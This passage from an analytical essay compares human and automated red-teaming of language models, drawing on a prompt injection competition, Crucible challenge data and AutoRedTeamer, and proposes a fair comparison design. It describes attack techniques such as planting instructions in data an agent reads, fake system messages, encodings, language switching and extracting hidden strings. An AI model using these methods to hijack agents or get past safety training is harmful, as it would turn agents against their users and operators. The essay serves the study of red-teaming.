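Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also tested people and a program on the same prompt injection scenarios. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They planted text in the data that an AI agent would read and succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which defense, if any, it had.

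The program was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, using feedback on how the target had responded. It ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries. The human red team and the program both attempted 29 scenarios, which covered several models and defenses.

| Attacker | Effort per scenario | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants together | Usually fewer than 500 people | 100% |
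| Best participant who tried all 29 | Varied | 75% |
| Automated search | One run of up to 800 queries | 69% |

Only three participants tried every scenario. The best of them beat the program by about two scenarios, which could easily be chance, and the other two did worse than the program.

The 100% is the combined result of a crowd that had many chances to break each scenario. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the program ran only once and would probably benefit from several runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. They also found that people needed fewer queries, but they counted a scenario as broken as soon as any participant succeeded within the query limit. With a limit of 50 queries each, 200 participants would have 10,000 queries in total.

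Nasr and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly with a script, so an average over all submissions would understate what skilled people can do. A program can make far more attempts than a person in the same time, so the number of attempts before the first success is not a fair measure of either side. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

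Such averages can be misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. A filter that screens incoming text is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference more likely reflects who attempted each version or how much practice they had.

The competition's scoring may also have influenced which techniques people used. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to drop any technique they didn't need. The program, which had no such incentive, tried encodings, several languages, unusual formats and fake system messages without specific instructions. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attempts "at a glance", but they did not count the techniques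 on either side.

### People who automated their own attacks

Human red-teamers often use programs as tools. Dreadnode, whose red-teaming agent attacked Llama Scout, also runs Crucible, a public site with hacking challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's language model challenges. Users could type their attempts into a chat window or send them from code. To solve a challenge, they had to achieve a goal such as extracting a hidden string.

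Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they automated at least some attempts, and in 47.6% of cases where they worked entirely by hand. Only 347 cases (5.2%) involved automation. The paper describes the 5.2% as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another, but it matches the share of cases.

Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but in their data a mixture of automated and manual sessions had a lower success rate (63.1%) than purely automated work (76.9%). Perhaps users switched methods mainly when they were struggling with a challenge, which would make the mixture look less effective than it is.

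Users chose their own methods, so those who automated may have been more skilled or more determined. The typical user made 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. A beginner who gave up after five messages counted as a failure for manual work. The manual and automated labels also depend partly on persistence, because the initial rules marked sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Language models helped classify less obvious sessions, but they often disagreed. GPT-4o labeled 881 sessions as automated, while Claude 3.7 labeled only 580.

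Mulla and colleagues suggest that users may have automated harder challenges more often, which could distort the comparison. Manual users would have solved about 48% if they had attempted the same mix of challenges as users who automated, according to a rough estimate from the paper's results for individual challenges. This is almost the same as the actual 47.6%, so the choice of challenges does not explain the gap, although differences between the users still could.

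Another likely explanation is the number of attempts. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average cannot cover all 868 automated sessions, because that would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts. That is still up to nine times the manual average, which matters because only about 2% of all attempts succeeded.

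Successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated work. Here too, users chose their method, and someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has little reason to write a script for it.

All of the researchers work at Dreadnode, so they have a commercial interest in automation. Many of the challenges, such as extracting a secret string or reaching a hidden database table, are closer to direct prompt injection than to the five jailbreak families. A method that works well on these challenges may not be as good at overcoming safety training.

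Mulla and colleagues report that automation also helped with techniques people usually carry out by hand, such as creative prompt injection, raising success by 37.1 percentage points. This suggests that scripts help people pursue an idea more thoroughly. It does not show that the scripts ran any attacks their users had not thought of, since the users decided what to automate.

### Human-made and machine-proposed attacks

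*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two sources of attacks using the same program, which chooses attacks from a library, combines them and records which combinations have worked. Its first library contained four attacks selected by the researchers. An AI agent then searched recent research papers and added eight more. Some were existing techniques, and others were proposed by the agent, such as attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references.

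Against Llama 3.1 70B, the program succeeded on 75% of 240 HarmBench requests with the four human-made attacks, 78% with the eight machine-proposed ones and 82% with all twelve. The paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but its tables give 82%. The three-point difference between the human-made and machine-proposed libraries is about seven requests, which could be due to chance. The machine-proposed library was also twice as large.

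The labels "human" and "machine" describe the libraries only loosely. One of the four human-made attacks, PAIR, uses a language model to refine its prompts, and the agent took many of its ideas from human-written papers. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can turn published research into useful attacks, which could help a team whose members keep repeating personas. It did not test the agent against live human testers.

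Zhou and colleagues also tested a single jailbreak written by a human expert. It succeeded on 14% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while PAIR and three other automated methods succeeded on at most 5%. AutoRedTeamer reached 28%, but its library included the expert's jailbreak, so up to half of its successes may have come from it.

### Testing who finds what the other misses

None of these results shows which combinations of techniques succeeded only for the human team or only for the automated one. Suppose a human team and a program each get a model to comply with 70 of 100 harmful requests. They may have used the same personas on the same requests, or the human team may have relied on personas while the program combined Welsh with misspelling. Only in the second case would the program have filled gaps in the human team's coverage.

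Damianakis and Psounis labeled both human and machine attacks with PIATLAS. But the human attacks came from LLMail-Inject and included failures, while the machine attacks were successes on AgentDojo. The attackers faced different agents, tasks and defenses, any of which could have affected their choice of technique.

In a fair comparison, human and automated red teams would have the same target, requests and information about the defense. The target should be one that some attackers can break and others can't. Budgets should also be divided the same way. If 20 people can each send 50 messages per request, the program should get 20 separate runs of 50 messages, since a single run of 1,000 could keep repeating one idea. Researchers should also report cost and working time, because the same number of messages costs far more when people write them.

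The same judge should assess every answer, and neither the judge nor the labelers should know who wrote the attack. The labelers should record every technique in an attack and the turn in which it appears. They also need a way to record techniques that the taxonomy lacks, or the results would omit any new technique that either side invented. Unlike AutoPI, the program should not receive the taxonomy in advance, because the count would then favor it over people who had never seen the list.

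Researchers would test the parts of a combination separately before crediting its success to the combination. They would then look for each successful combination in the other team's log, including its failed attempts. If a combination worked for the program but people never tried it, it was a blind spot. People who tried it and failed may have been unlucky or carried it out badly.

Even two similar human teams will find somewhat different combinations, so the experiment needs a baseline. Researchers could randomly split the testers into two halves. If each half finds 30 combinations and 20 are the same, each has found ten that the other missed. A program that also finds 30, and shares 20 with the first half, adds no more than another group of testers would. If it shares only eight, it has found 22 that the first half missed, and the case for using it is much stronger.

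Randomly assigning some testers to use translation and encoding software would help explain the gaps. If they found most of the combinations that only the program had used successfully before, the testers without the software probably lacked tools or skills more than ideas.

A first attempt would take less work if it reused the 29 scenarios from Nasr and colleagues, in which people and a program have already attacked the same systems. Labelers could apply one taxonomy to both sets of successful attacks and count the combinations of techniques that appear in only one set. The scoring rewarded short human attacks, so the count might understate how often people combine techniques. The comparison would also cover only prompt injection, and testing all five jailbreak families would require a new experiment with conversations.
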